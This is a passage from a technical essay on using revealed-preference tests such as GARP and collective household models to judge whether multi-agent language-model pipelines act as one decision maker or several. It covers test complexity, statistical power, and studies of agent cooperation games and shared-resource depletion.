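x¹_st + x²_st ≥ 1.

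For chains, the test requires x¹_su + x¹_ut ≤ 1 + x¹_st, and likewise for the second member. Standard software searches for values that satisfy every inequality. When a partial assignment violates one, the software skips every combination that contains it, so it rarely has to examine them all.

### How hard the search can get

*On the complexity of testing the Collective Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Talla Nobibon and Spieksma, 2010) proves that testing this axiom is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

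Deb (2010), in *An Efficient Nonparametric Test of the Collective Household Model*, proves the same result for a simpler model in which each purchase is a single member's choice. Deb also shows how to construct prices and purchases that produce any pattern of affordable and unaffordable bundles, so the economics doesn't rule out the hardest cases.

The construction uses N² goods for N observations, far more than a typical experiment, but such problems can be hard even with few goods. In *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, Boodaghians and Vetta (2015) study the problem of finding the smallest number of purchases an analyst must delete so that the rest satisfy GARP. A fast method solves this problem for two goods, but it is NP-complete for three.

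These results describe the worst cases, and real records are usually easier to test. Cherchye and colleagues built 200 artificial records of 40 observations each from a Russian household survey. On average, only about 15 observations in a record were involved in any GARP violation, and these fell into about three groups that could be tested separately. The median running time was 15 seconds. The program could not decide three records within an hour, and the longest of the others took 43 minutes. On records designed to generate as many inequalities as possible, the program took 7 seconds for 10 observations and 432 seconds for 20. Doubling the observations multiplied the time by about 63, whereas it would multiply the T³ steps of a GARP check by 8.

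When all goods are private, the program searches for a division of the goods instead. *Revealed preference tests of collectively rational consumption behavior* (Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues, 2015) proves that this problem is also NP-complete, but its integer program solved records of up to 120 observations within ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. The paper also presents a faster search that makes partly random changes to a division and keeps those that reduce the contradictions. Without a time limit, this search found a consistent division for a record of more than 500 observations.

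An experiment with a few goods and 100 price lists is therefore probably feasible. A more serious problem is that records pass the test so easily. Each of the 200 Russian records combined the purchases of five unrelated couples. Only two records satisfied GARP, but all 197 for which the program produced a result were compatible with two efficient members. For the other three, the researchers tested thousands of smaller samples and found no violation. The test could not distinguish these ten-person records from the purchases of two people.

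### Results that settle nothing

The conditions on total purchases are necessary for two efficient members, so a record that breaks them rules out such a pair. A record that meets them might still have no division of goods and prices that explains it as the purchases of two efficient members.

Conversely, purchases can fail a *sufficient* condition even though two efficient members could have produced them. Cherchye and colleagues' 2009 study uses a simple family of such conditions. On each occasion, one member gets a fraction α of every good and the other gets the rest, and the analyst may choose who gets the smaller part. If some series of choices makes both members' records satisfy GARP, two efficient members could have produced the purchases. If none does, a more complicated division still might.

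With α = 0.5, both members always get half of everything, so the condition is the same as GARP for the group. With α = 0, one member gets everything on each occasion, as in the alternation described in the previous section. There are at most 2^T series of choices to try, or 256 for eight observations.

| Test | If the record passes | If the record fails |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition on totals | Undecided | No two efficient members |
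| Sufficient condition with fixed shares | Two efficient members could have produced it | Undecided |
| Exact test, all goods private or all public | Two members of that kind could have produced it | No two members of that kind |

A record that meets the necessary condition but fails the sufficient one is undecided. Some faster methods also leave records undecided. Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues derive a necessary condition that a computer can always check quickly in *Heuristics for deciding collectively rational consumption behavior*, but they give an example that meets it and fails their sufficient condition. The partly random search for a division can only return "yes" or "undecided", because failing to find a division doesn't show that none exists. An experimenter should report undecided records separately instead of counting them as passes.

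### More members need more goods and more observations

Ruling out that a system consists of M efficient members, using only totals, takes at least M + 1 goods and M + 1 observations, so two members require three of each. With only M goods, each member could have all of one good, and with only M observations, each could have everything on one occasion, so either explanation would fit any totals.

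The argument that ruled out two members extends to M members. Among M + 1 bundles, at least one is nobody's favourite, and that purchase was inefficient if the group could have bought all the other bundles together for less than it spent. This argument guarantees a rejection only if that condition holds on every occasion. In a design where one good costs K times as much as each of the others, this requires K to be greater than M.

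These requirements are already hard to meet for a pipeline with a planner, a coder and a reviewer. If the experimenter offers three resources and records only the pipeline's total purchases of each, no data can rule out three members making efficient joint decisions, no matter how many price lists the pipeline faces.

These requirements are impractical for a mixture-of-experts model if the analyst counts every expert as a member. With 256 experts in a layer, a rejection would take at least 257 goods and 257 observations, and in the design above one good would have to cost more than 256 times as much as the others. The experiments with language models described earlier used two goods and 25 rounds. Any record of that size would pass whatever the model bought, so the test would have no power on an ordinary dataset. The analyst would first have to combine the experts into two or three groups,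 as proposed earlier.

### Estimating the number of members

An analyst can try to estimate the number of members from how purchases respond to prices, instead of assuming it. Each entry S_ij of the *Slutsky matrix*, which Browning and Chiappori studied, is the compensated response of purchases of good i to the price of good j. An experimenter can measure an entry directly by changing one price, adjusting the budget to compensate, and comparing average purchases.

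The matrix is symmetric for one decision maker, and symmetric plus a matrix of rank one for an efficient couple. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns in its rows, so in a matrix of rank one every row is a multiple of the same row. Chiappori and Ekeland extended the result to larger groups. Cherchye and colleagues report that, for M members, the departure from symmetry has rank at most M − 1. This is because M members have M − 1 relative weights. Each weight adds one pattern, which combines how prices affect the weight with how the weight affects purchases.

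The analyst can remove the symmetric part by subtracting the matrix's mirror image, which leaves a matrix D with entries D_ij = S_ij − S_ji. Each relative weight adds at most 2 to the rank of D. A rank of 2 therefore implies at least two members, and a rank of 4 at least three. If there are only two members, every set of four goods must satisfy

D₁₂D₃₄ − D₁₃D₂₄ + D₁₄D₂₃ = 0.

With only four goods, the two-member condition always holds, because the budget constraint makes one of the patterns redundant. The two-member test therefore needs five goods. By the same reasoning, rejecting M members takes at least 2M + 1 goods, or 513 for 256 experts. Random variation also gives almost any estimated matrix the highest possible rank, so the analyst needs many draws and a statistical test of which patterns are larger than chance would produce.

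Distribution factors offer another way to estimate the number of decision makers. Dauphin and Fortin (2001), in *A test of collective rationality for multi-person households*, use them for this and to test efficiency. As shown earlier, any two factors have proportional effects across goods when there are two members. With M members, the factors work through M − 1 relative weights, so a table of their effects has rank at most M − 1.

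This example uses the earlier planner and reviewer, whose taste shares for search, code runs and checks are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and adds a coder with shares of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The budget is 100 and every price is 1.

| Factor moves 0.1 of the weight | Search | Code runs | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From planner to reviewer | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| From planner to coder | −4 | +3 | +1 |

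The two rows aren't proportional, so one relative weight can't explain them and there must be at least three members. Economists can use the same test to check whether children take part in household decisions. If the effects of two factors on a family's purchases aren't proportional, someone besides the two parents, such as a teenager, may have a say in the spending.

This method needs at least M − 1 factors and M goods to reveal M members. It is less demanding than the Slutsky method, but an experimenter has to find several factors that change influence without changing preferences.

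When each purchase is one member's decision, the analyst can look for the smallest number of groups into which the purchases can be sorted so that each group satisfies GARP. Deb's fast approximate method removes purchases one at a time, starting with those that have the fewest links to the rest. It then returns each to the first group where it creates no contradiction, or starts a new group if there is none.

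Deb tested this on 1,000 simulated households in which two members took turns at random over 100 purchases. The method sorted the purchases into two groups in 662 households, three groups in 159 and four in 4. In the other 175, a single group was enough. Deb counts these 175 results as correct because one decision maker could have made all 100 purchases, but they show that a correct answer to the mathematical problem can still miss a member.

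The Slutsky and distribution-factor methods can also miss members who share preferences or whose relative weights never change. Their estimates of the number of members are therefore lower bounds, and they don't identify which components are the members.

### Power and predictive success

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the model when something else produced the data. For revealed preference tests, economists usually take random choice as the alternative. They simulate a buyer who spends the whole budget but divides it at random, and calculate the share of simulated records that the test rejects.

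*Predictive success* is the share of real buyers' records that pass minus the share of random records that pass. If 95% of real records and 94% of random ones pass, predictive success is only 1 percentage point. A model that fits every possible record scores zero.

Cherchye and colleagues' 2009 study reports the numbers needed for this calculation. It covers 108 single people and 148 couples in Russia, each observed eight times between 1994 and 2003, with purchases of 21 kinds of goods. The researchers tested each household separately, so they didn't have to assume different people had the same tastes. All the singles satisfied GARP, but 31 couples did not. Every couple met the necessary condition for two efficient members.

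To measure power, they created 1,000 random records for each couple. In these records, a random buyer left out each good as often as the couple did and otherwise spent a random share of the budget on it. The table shows the results for the sufficient conditions, in percent. Predictive success, in percentage points, is calculated from the published figures.

| Smaller share, α | Couples passing | Random records passing | Predictive success |
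|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (same as GARP) | 79.05 | 87.37 | −8.32 |
| 0.49 | 89.19 | 89.83 | −0.64 |
| 0.45 | 99.32 | 95.95 | +3.37 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 97.85 | +2.15 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 99.23 | +0.77 |
| 0 (one member gets everything) | 100 | 99.95 | +0.05 |

The couples satisfied GARP less often than random buyers did. This counts against the unitary model, but it may also reflect how the random buyers spend. They spread their money over most of the goods every time, whereas the survey recorded only one week's purchases in each round, and a couple might buy clothes one week and none the next. The random buyers' purchases may therefore vary less than the couples' do.

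The collective model does slightly better, scoring at most 3.37 points, when one member gets 45% and the other 55%. The general model can't score above 0.05 points, because any random record that fits two members who take turns also fits the general model. All 148 couples pass its test, but the test rejects at most one random record in 2,000, so passing is almost no evidence that they are efficient.

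Cherchye and colleagues give more weight to another measure of power, the probability that at least one of 148 random households fails the test. With α = 0.4 this probability is 96.3%, although the test rejects only 2.15% of individual random records. The first figure is high mostly because there are many households. If each of the 148 has a 2.15% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 96%. The 2.15% is the relevant figure for testing a single pipeline.

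They also tried a stricter version, which let the members' shares change only at the points where a couple's purchases began to violate GARP. With α = 0.2, 147 of the 148 couples passed and the test rejected 11.11% of random records, so predictive success rises to 10.4 points. This comparison looks unfair because the researchers chose the dates to suit each couple's actual purchases and, judging by the power figures, seem to have tested the random records with those same dates. A fairer comparison would choose new dates for each random record, or fix the dates in advance for everyone.

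### Raising power before collecting data

An experimenter testing a pipeline sets the prices and can calculate a design's power before running the experiment, whereas economists using surveys have to accept whatever prices people happened to face.

The earlier design has 60 credits and three price lists, each of which makes a different resource four times as expensive as the other two. If a program divides the credits at random, with every division equally likely, its purchase under one list is affordable under a given other list one time in five, and under both other lists one time in fifteen. These probabilities imply that GARP rejects 11.7% of random records.

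The two-member test rejects almost no random records. For a rejection, both alternatives together must cost less than 60 credits on all three occasions. This requires the shares of the budget that the program spends on cheap resources to add up to less than one third over the three occasions, which has a probability below 2 in 100,000. Repeating each list 20 times creates 8,000 sets of three purchases, but even then fewer than one random record in eight would contain such a set. Contradictions that involve more than three purchases could raise the power somewhat, which the experimenter can check by simulation.

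If the expensive resource costs twice as much as the others instead of four times, the share of random records that GARP rejects rises to 29%, because more purchases are affordable under the other lists. But this argument cannot rule out two efficient members at a ratio of 2, since it requires a ratio greater than the number of members. To test both models, an experimenter could use mild price differences in some rounds and large ones in others.

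Logs raise the test's power much more. Suppose that all three resources are private, the logs show who used every unit, and two agents each divide 30 credits at random. Each agent's record violates GARP with probability 11.7%, so the chance that at least one does is 22%. With the same three price lists, this is at least 10,000 times the power of the test on totals alone. An experimenter should therefore try to find resources that clearly belong to one agent before collecting more rounds of data.

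The experimenter can also choose each budget based on earlier purchases. Cherchye and colleagues suggest adapting a method by Blundell, Browning and Crawford for finding the sequence of budgets most likely to expose a contradiction. Suppose a pipeline has bought (12,6,6) at prices (4,1,1). At prices (1,4,1) this bundle costs 42 credits. If the experimenter offers 43 credits instead of 60, the pipeline can still afford the old bundle, so buying something else reveals a preference for the new one. The smaller budget also makes the new bundle more likely to have been affordable the first time, which would complete a contradiction. The simulated random buyer must face budgets chosen by the same rule, or the estimate of power will be wrong.

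A language model is more likely to misread prices, or to split its credits equally, than to choose at random with every division equally likely. These behaviors are therefore worth simulating too, to see how often the test rejects each one. Whatever the prices, the test has no power against equal splitting, because equal splitting always satisfies GARP.

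## Whether components reach efficient outcomes

The power calculations above compare efficient members with a buyer that chooses at random. For a pipeline, a more realistic alternative is a group of agents with stable preferences that coordinate badly. The collective model assumes that members reach Pareto-efficient outcomes, so a system can fail the test either because it has no members or because its members waste part of the budget.

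For example, the coder and the writer described earlier failed the test because both preferred a purchase that the pipeline could have made for half its budget. Their preferences could still have been stable. Perhaps each requested searches on the first occasion without knowing that the other was doing the same.

Economists often defend the assumption that couples reach efficient outcomes by arguing that partners know each other's tastes and have years to notice and correct waste. Agents in a budget experiment may know little about each other. The experimenter also clears their memory between rounds to keep the choices independent, so the agents can't learn to cooperate from one round to the next.

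### Tests on simulated radars and drones

Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022), in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, applied the collective test to simulated radars that track the same target. As in the single-radar test described earlier, the target's movements serve as prices. Each radar's signal is its share of the purchase, and a limit on the network's total power is the budget. The radars count as coordinating if they divide the power Pareto-efficiently.

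The observer sees the network's total output and at least some of each radar's own output. The goods are therefore private and partly assignable, so the observer can use the integer program that Cherchye and colleagues developed for households with such goods.

The simulation had three radars, two goods and ten occasions. The record from efficient radars passed the test. The test rejected 95 of 100 records in which every radar's output was random. With only two goods, the totals alone could never have led to a rejection, so these rejections depended on seeing part of each radar's output.

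Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, applied a similar test to groups of drones. A radar's signal serves as the prices and the drones' manoeuvres as the quantities. The observer sees every drone's response, so the test doesn't have to search for a division of the quantities among the drones, and a linear programme is enough. The programme searches, for each drone separately, for utility levels U and positive numbers λ that satisfy Afriat's inequalities.

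A group therefore passes exactly when each drone satisfies GARP on its own. As in any test with private goods and complete logs, consistent drones with separate budgets would pass even if they never communicated. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that the test can show whether drones are coordinating or following independent policies, but passing doesn't rule out independent policies like these.

The simulations don't address this either. In both papers, the uncoordinated agents respond at random, so they have no preferences. The tests therefore detected inconsistent agents rather than consistent agents that failed to cooperate.

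### Constant or changing weights

The 2022 paper's definition of coordination allows the Pareto weights to change on every occasion, though its simulation fixes them at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The 2025 paper's theorem assumes constant weights, and its simulation of the detector gives each drone a weight of one third, but the paper's linear programme doesn't enforce constant weights.

For example, suppose the purchases are (45,10) at prices (2,1) and (10,45) at prices (1,2), and the first member gets all of the first good while the second member gets all of the second. The inequalities then require the first member's λ to be at least twice as high on the second occasion as on the first, and the second member's λ to be at least twice as high on the first occasion as on the second. Both conditions can hold because each member has their own λ, so the record passes. Yet no constant weights fit the record,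 because the total purchases violate GARP.

To test for constant weights, an analyst can require all members to have the same λ on each occasion, because constant weights let the analyst scale the utility functions so that one more credit is worth the same to every member on that occasion. The programme is still linear, and it now rejects this record. Neither paper includes this version of the test.

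When a group's weights are constant, its totals look like those of one agent, so the totals of either simulated group could have come from a single radar or drone. This doesn't matter for the papers' purpose, since the observer already knows how many agents there are. But an experimenter would learn little from these tests about whether a pipeline behaves like one decision maker or several.

Two of the three utility functions in the simulated groups also lack the diminishing returns that the theorem assumes. One multiplies the two quantities, so doubling both quadruples utility. With these functions, the weighted sum is highest when one agent gets the whole budget, so an exact solution would involve no sharing.

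### A detector for noisy data

Snow and Krishnamurthy also consider an observer who measures each response with some error. The observer must know the distribution of the errors, a stronger requirement than Aguiar and Kashaev's condition that the errors average zero.

First, the observer adds an allowance Φ to the inequalities for each agent i and finds the smallest one that makes the agent's record consistent:

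Uⁱ_s − Uⁱ_k ≤ λⁱ_k (p_k·(qⁱ_s − qⁱ_k) + Φⁱ).

The agent in the earlier example bought (20,10) alone and (10,20) in the pipeline, and each time the other bundle would have cost 10 less. The smallest allowance that removes the contradiction is 10. The test statistic for the group is the largest allowance that any agent needs.

Next, the observer simulates the errors many times. Each time, the observer records Ψ, the most that the errors could have distorted any of the cost comparisons:

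Ψ = max p_k·(εⁱ_k − εⁱ_s),

where ε is the error and the maximum is over all agents and pairs of occasions. If the agents' true responses are efficient, the allowance can never exceed the Ψ produced by the actual errors.

Finally, the observer chooses a threshold γ and rejects efficiency if the share of simulated values of Ψ that reach the allowance is below γ. With γ = 0.05 and an allowance of 10, the observer rejects if only 1% of the simulated values reach 10, but not if 30% do. The test rejects an efficient group with probability at most γ.

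This guarantee doesn't limit the chance of missing an inefficient group. With three agents and ten occasions, Ψ is the largest of 270 possible distortions, so the detector may fail to flag contradictions much larger than a typical error would cause.

The simulation used three drones and ten occasions, with 300 repetitions. When the drones were efficient, essentially all the values of Ψ exceeded the allowance at every noise level tested, so there were no false alarms. When the drones responded at random, a smaller share did, but that share rose with the noise, which made random drones harder to distinguish from efficient ones. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest setting γ close to 1 when there is little noise, to catch more uncoordinated groups. That would have worked in their simulation, but it makes the guarantee almost worthless, because γ = 0.99 guarantees only that the chance of a false alarm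 is at most 99%.

If the data pass the test, the observer can use the utility functions constructed from U and λ to predict each agent's response to new prices. Noise makes these predictions unreliable, so the 2025 paper adds a method that minimises the worst expected error over all distributions close to the observed data. At a noise variance of 1, the method reduced the average prediction error by about 15% and the worst error by about 12%.

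A pipeline's logs record purchases exactly, so an experimenter using this detector would have to treat variation in the agents' choices as the error. They would have to estimate that variation, as before, from runs of each agent alone.

### Language models in cooperation games

Researchers can test efficiency more directly in games with known payoffs, because they can calculate the efficient outcome. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six such games. Ten copies of one model normally played together in two groups of five, and each model played every game 50 times.

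One game tests coordination. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. If all players choose 10, each gets 10, and nobody can gain by choosing less.

In the shared-resource game, each of ten players can take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The remaining tokens triple, and the players divide them equally. A player who takes one more token gains 0.7 overall, because their share of the pool falls by 0.3, while the other nine lose 2.7 in total. Each player ends up with 30 tokens if nobody takes any, and 10 if everyone takes 10.

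Kumar and colleagues report that 64% of results in the coordination game were close to the efficient outcome, compared with 0.5% in the shared-resource game. They describe these as results for models, but a single model out of 41 would be 2.4%, so the percentages probably refer to individual runs.

Some of the success in the coordination game may come from a habit of choosing high numbers. Several small models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B, chose an effort of at least 9.9 on average but also took at least 9.5 tokens from the shared pool. Larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B took between 4.1 and 5.3.

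The study's measure of efficiency is also narrower than Pareto efficiency, because it compares each result with the single outcome that has the highest total payoff. If one player takes 10 tokens and the others take none, that player gets 37 and the others get 27 each. This falls short of the highest total, but it is Pareto-efficient, since the others can't do better without making that player worse off. The difference between the measures doesn't explain the inefficiency of copies of a model that all take about the same amount. If everyone takes 5, each player gets 20 when each could have had 30, so the result is not Pareto-efficient either.

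Kumar and colleagues also had the models work as teams on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents prepared the data, built models, evaluated them and wrote the report, using one pool of credits. Models that withdrew more in a team-production game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, even after the researchers controlled for model size and benchmark scores. The larger withdrawals are hard to interpret as greed, because the efficient choice in that game is to withdraw 6 out of 10. Models that made more effort in the coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports.

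Neither the size of the shared budget, which ranged from $0.50 to $10, nor hiding the budget from the agents had a clear effect on the reports. The budget may therefore rarely have been binding, in which case the agents had little reason to ration their spending. The quality of a report also doesn't show whether the agents divided their credits efficiently.

### Agents sharing an energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied a resource that replenishes over time. In each run, four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 managed electricity for 24 rounds. Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours at night and had a surplus of 7.25 during the day. It could store its surplus or contribute it to a shared reserve. At night it could draw on the reserve, cut some of its demand, or fall back on the utility grid.

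The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full, and the researchers varied how quickly it recovered. The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round beyond their own surplus. The researchers told each agent to maintain its own service and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity. The agents couldn't communicate, see each other's past choices or find out how long the run would last.

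The reserve gap in the table is the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a share of that level. The last two columns show a calculated benchmark in which each agent maximises only its own service. A discount factor of 0.95 means service in each round counts 5% less than service in the round before.

| Fastest replenishment per round | Average reserve gap, by model family | Benchmark gap, discount factor 0.90 | Benchmark gap, discount factor 0.95 |
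|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | About 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | About 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.132 to 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 to 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

All three families preserved the reserve when it recovered quickly enough to meet demand, but drained it when it didn't, which left them with less electricity from it later. A planner who maximised the whole group's service with a discount factor of 0.95 would have kept the reserve at least half full in every condition, so the agents could have avoided draining it.

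Conflict between the agents may not be the main cause of the depletion. In the benchmark, purely self-interested agents also preserved the reserve if they cared enough about later rounds. The observed depletion looks more like the behaviour of impatient agents. If the agents did place little value on later rounds, some of the depletion may have been efficient by their own preferences, though such preferences would fit badly with their instruction to maintain service for as long as the run lasted.

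The two studies suggest that experimenters shouldn't assume efficiency when agents draw separately on a shared resource. Efficiency is more plausible when agents agree on one purchase before spending anything, or when ordinary code picks the bundle with the highest weighted score, but neither study tested these designs. Both studies also used copies of a single model, and neither included the strongest models now available.

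An experimenter could also test directly for inefficiency. After the pipeline chooses a purchase, the experimenter privately offers each agent several other bundles that the pipeline could have afforded. If every agent prefers the same alternative to the purchase, the purchase was inefficient. Some offers should be clearly worse than the purchase, to check whether the agents accept whatever the experimenter suggests.

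### Two agents and one pool of credits

In a noncooperative model, each member chooses what is best for itself, taking the others' choices as given. A constructed example shows how this differs from efficient choice.

A planner and a reviewer share 120 credits. Each takes what it wants for its own private reasoning, and the credits left over pay for checks on their joint answer. Reasoning and checks both cost 1 credit per unit. If agent i buys x_i units of reasoning and the pipeline buys G checks, the agent's utility is

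log x_i + log G.

Without cooperation, each agent keeps taking credits until one more is worth the same to it in private reasoning as in checks. This happens when x_i = G, so the planner, the reviewer and the checks each get 40 credits. An efficient compromise with equal weights instead maximises

log x₁ + log x₂ + 2 log G,

which gives 30 credits to each agent and 60 to checks.

| Outcome | Reasoning, each agent | Checks | Value of one more check to each agent, in credits |
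|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Efficient | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |

Both agents prefer the efficient outcome, because 30 × 60 is greater than 40 × 40. They fail to reach it because an agent that takes a credit ignores the lost check's value to the other agent. The problem gets worse in larger groups, and four such agents would leave only 24 credits for checks, while the efficient amount would still be 60.

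The collective test can't detect this waste from changes in the price of checks. The noncooperative agents spend 80 credits on reasoning and 40 on checks at any price, and a fixed split of spending always satisfies GARP. Even complete logs don't help, because the same purchases would be efficient for two agents that valued checks half as much. To detect the waste, the experimenter can give each agent 60 credits to spend alone. Each would spend 30 on reasoning and 30 on checks, which shows how much it values checks.

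The two models also make different predictions about how the division of credits affects purchases. Suppose each agent has 60 credits and can pay for its own reasoning or for checks. Without cooperation, each spends 40 on reasoning and 20 on checks. If the planner instead has 70 credits and the reviewer 50, they contribute 30 and 10 to checks, and total purchases of each kind stay the same. These totals change only when one agent has less than 40 credits and stops paying for checks. If the planner has 90 and the reviewer 30, the reviewer spends all 30 on reasoning, while the planner spends 45 on reasoning and 45 on checks.

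Efficient agents whose weights matched their accounts would respond to the move from 60 and 60 credits to 70 and 50. The planner would get 35 credits of reasoning and the reviewer 25, with 60 still going to checks. An experimenter who moves a few credits between agents and sees no change in what they buy can't conclude that the pipeline has a single decision maker, because noncooperative agents could produce the same result.

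### Testing for noncooperative choice

The revealed preference test for a noncooperative household also uses personalised prices, but they don't have to add up to the market price. A member who pays for a shared good buys it until the last unit is worth its full price to that member alone, and a member who values that unit less pays nothing. The *highest* personalised price for each shared good must therefore equal the market price. In the example, a check costs 1 credit, and the two agents' personalised prices are 1 each if they don't cooperate and 0.5 each if they are efficient.

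Each member's record must still satisfy GARP at that member's personalised prices, so some purchases can fail the test. In the earlier record, a pipeline buys 12 units of whichever resource costs 4 credits and 6 units of each resource that costs 1. If both members use everything, then on each occasion at least one member's personalised price for the expensive resource is 4, and their prices for the others are at most 1. At those prices, the other two bundles would each have cost less than the one bought, so this member strictly prefers the bundle bought to both. Each of the three bundles must therefore be some member's favourite, but with only two members, one of them would need two favourites, which is impossible. As shown earlier, two efficient members who share everything couldn't have made these purchases either, so the record fails whether or not the members cooperate.

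A related test applies to *potential games*. In these games, a single function, called the potential, changes by the same amount as an agent's own utility whenever that agent alone changes its choice. In the example with 120 credits, the potential is

log x₁ + log x₂ + log G.

The potential is highest at the noncooperative outcome, where each term gets 40 credits. The benefit of checks appears once in the potential but once per agent in the efficient sum. Selfish agents can therefore behave as if they shared one objective, even when the result is bad for both. Not every game has a potential, and there may be none if one agent wants more of something that another wants less of.

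Krishnamurthy covers a revealed preference test for potential games in which the potential has diminishing returns. If each agent has its own budget and the logs show everything it bought, Afriat's reasoning leads to the following condition. The analyst looks for one potential level V for each occasion, and a positive λ for each agent and occasion, such that for every pair of occasions

V_s − V_k ≤ Σ_i λⁱ_k p_k·(qⁱ_s − qⁱ_k).

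Adding up the drones' inequalities for all agents gives exactly this condition, with V as the sum of the agents' utility levels. Any record that passes the drones' test therefore also passes this one, so we can't tell from a pass on both whether the agents cooperate.

A record that fails the drones' test but passes the potential test is more informative. In an earlier example, a planner bought (20,10) at prices (2,1) and then (10,20) at prices (1,2), while a reviewer bought (10,40) and then (40,10). The planner's choices contradict each other, so the pair fails the drones' test. But the pair passes the potential test, for instance with every λ equal to 1 and the same V on both occasions. The planner may therefore have been responding sensibly to what the reviewer was buying.

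## What a pass or a failure would show

Most results of these tests have several possible explanations, as the planner's contradictory choices did above. The table gives the strongest conclusion each combination of results supports, assuming the analyst tests total purchases for two members and treats the recorded choices as exact.

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Passes both tests | One fixed utility function could have produced these choices |
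| Fails the unitary test, passes the collective test | No fixed utility function could have produced them, but two efficient members could have |
| Fails both tests | Two efficient members of the assumed kind could not have produced them either |
| Fails the unitary test, collective test undecided | No fixed utility function could have produced them |

Andrews points out that if a record satisfies GARP, no other test of the same data can reject utility maximisation. Only new choices could overturn the result. But many utility functions fit the same record, and a group with fixed weights would also pass, so a pass does not show what the system is maximising or how many components influence it.

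With the second result, the record leaves open the possibility that the pipeline contains two decision makers, but does not establish it. An analyst is most likely to overstate this result, by reporting that the pipeline does contain two.

A failure of both tests rules out more, but what it rules out depends on the analyst's assumptions about which goods are private and whether any member dislikes them. The choices might still come from three efficient members, two members who waste part of the budget, or one model that misreads prices.

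If the logs assign some goods to particular agents, a record can also pass the unitary test but fail the collective one, as shown earlier. We can then conclude at most that those agents could not have made the purchases efficiently.

### Why a pass does not show that members exist

A group with any given weight μ behaves like a single agent. One agent whose tastes change with μ would therefore buy the same totals as two members, so no amount of data on totals could distinguish the two cases.

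Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, show how easily several preferences can explain one person's choices. Suppose a person picks one option from every possible menu drawn from N options. Then N − 1 rankings are always enough to make each choice the best available option according to at least one ranking.

The proof starts with an option b that the chooser doesn't pick from the full menu. For every other option a, the proof includes a ranking with a first and b second. If the chooser picks a from some menu, the ranking that starts with a explains the choice. If the chooser picks b, the menu can't be the full one, so some option x is missing. The ranking that starts with x then puts b above everything else available.

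With three options, two rankings can therefore explain any choices. If two rankings explained every choice among many options, that would show a real regularity in the choices, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that almost all possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings. Even then, the rankings need not correspond to parts of the system.

Suppose a pipeline has one agent that scores options for accuracy and another that scores them for cost. The pipeline chooses the most accurate option if that option is more than 90% accurate, and otherwise the cheapest. Both agents' scores affect the choices, but a single ranking explains every choice. Options above 90% come first, from most to least accurate, and the rest follow, from cheapest to most expensive.

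Now suppose the pipeline chooses the most accurate option unless it costs more than 10 credits, in which case it chooses the cheapest.

| Option | Accuracy | Cost in credits |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 5 |
| Y | 95% | 20 |
| Z | 60% | 1 |

Given only X and Z, the pipeline chooses X. If Y is also available, Y is the most accurate but too expensive, so the pipeline chooses Z. No single ranking can produce both choices. With the same agents, a small change to the rule has increased the number of rankings needed from one to two. Kalai and colleagues describe both kinds of rule, using the example of a person who weighs morality against self-interest.

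The number of rankings can also be far too high. If a voter always picks the median candidate from lists drawn from 100 candidates, explaining the choices takes more than 40 rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a better explanation may be that the voter tries to balance two opposed criteria every time. Their method can't produce this explanation because it requires a single ranking to settle each choice.

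Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, find that models combining several selves' preferences into a decision typically have no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited. This holds even if the researcher knows exactly how the preferences combine. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), shows that, under one further assumption, at most five "reasons", or utility functions, are generically enough to explain each "mistake", so 20 could explain a record with four mistakes. An analyst who adds selves until the model fits will therefore nearly always succeed. The number of selves should be based on the system's design and set before anyone looks at the choices.

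### Other explanations of inconsistent choices

A language model can be inconsistent even when no other agent is involved. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more desirable in one respect than the statement below it. A model chose between every statement and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If its values are coherent, it should choose a higher statement over a given alternative at least as often as a lower one. The table shows how often this held across all seven statements against the same alternative.

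| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This criterion is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure. Still, even the best of these results includes a reversal in about a quarter of the comparisons, and each model was answering alone. An analyst who finds contradictions in a pipeline should therefore first check whether its underlying model also produces them alone.

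The following checks could help separate the main rival explanations from a collective account.

| Rival explanation | What the experimenter changes | What would favour a collective account |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt framing | The wording and the order of the options | The same contradictions appear with every wording |
| Calculation errors | Gives the model a calculator and time to reason | The contradictions remain after the arithmetic is correct |
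| Context carried between queries | Starts a new session each time and shuffles the price lists | The contradictions remain in any order |
| Several selves in one chooser | Lets each component spend the whole budget alone | Each component is consistent alone, but the group isn't |

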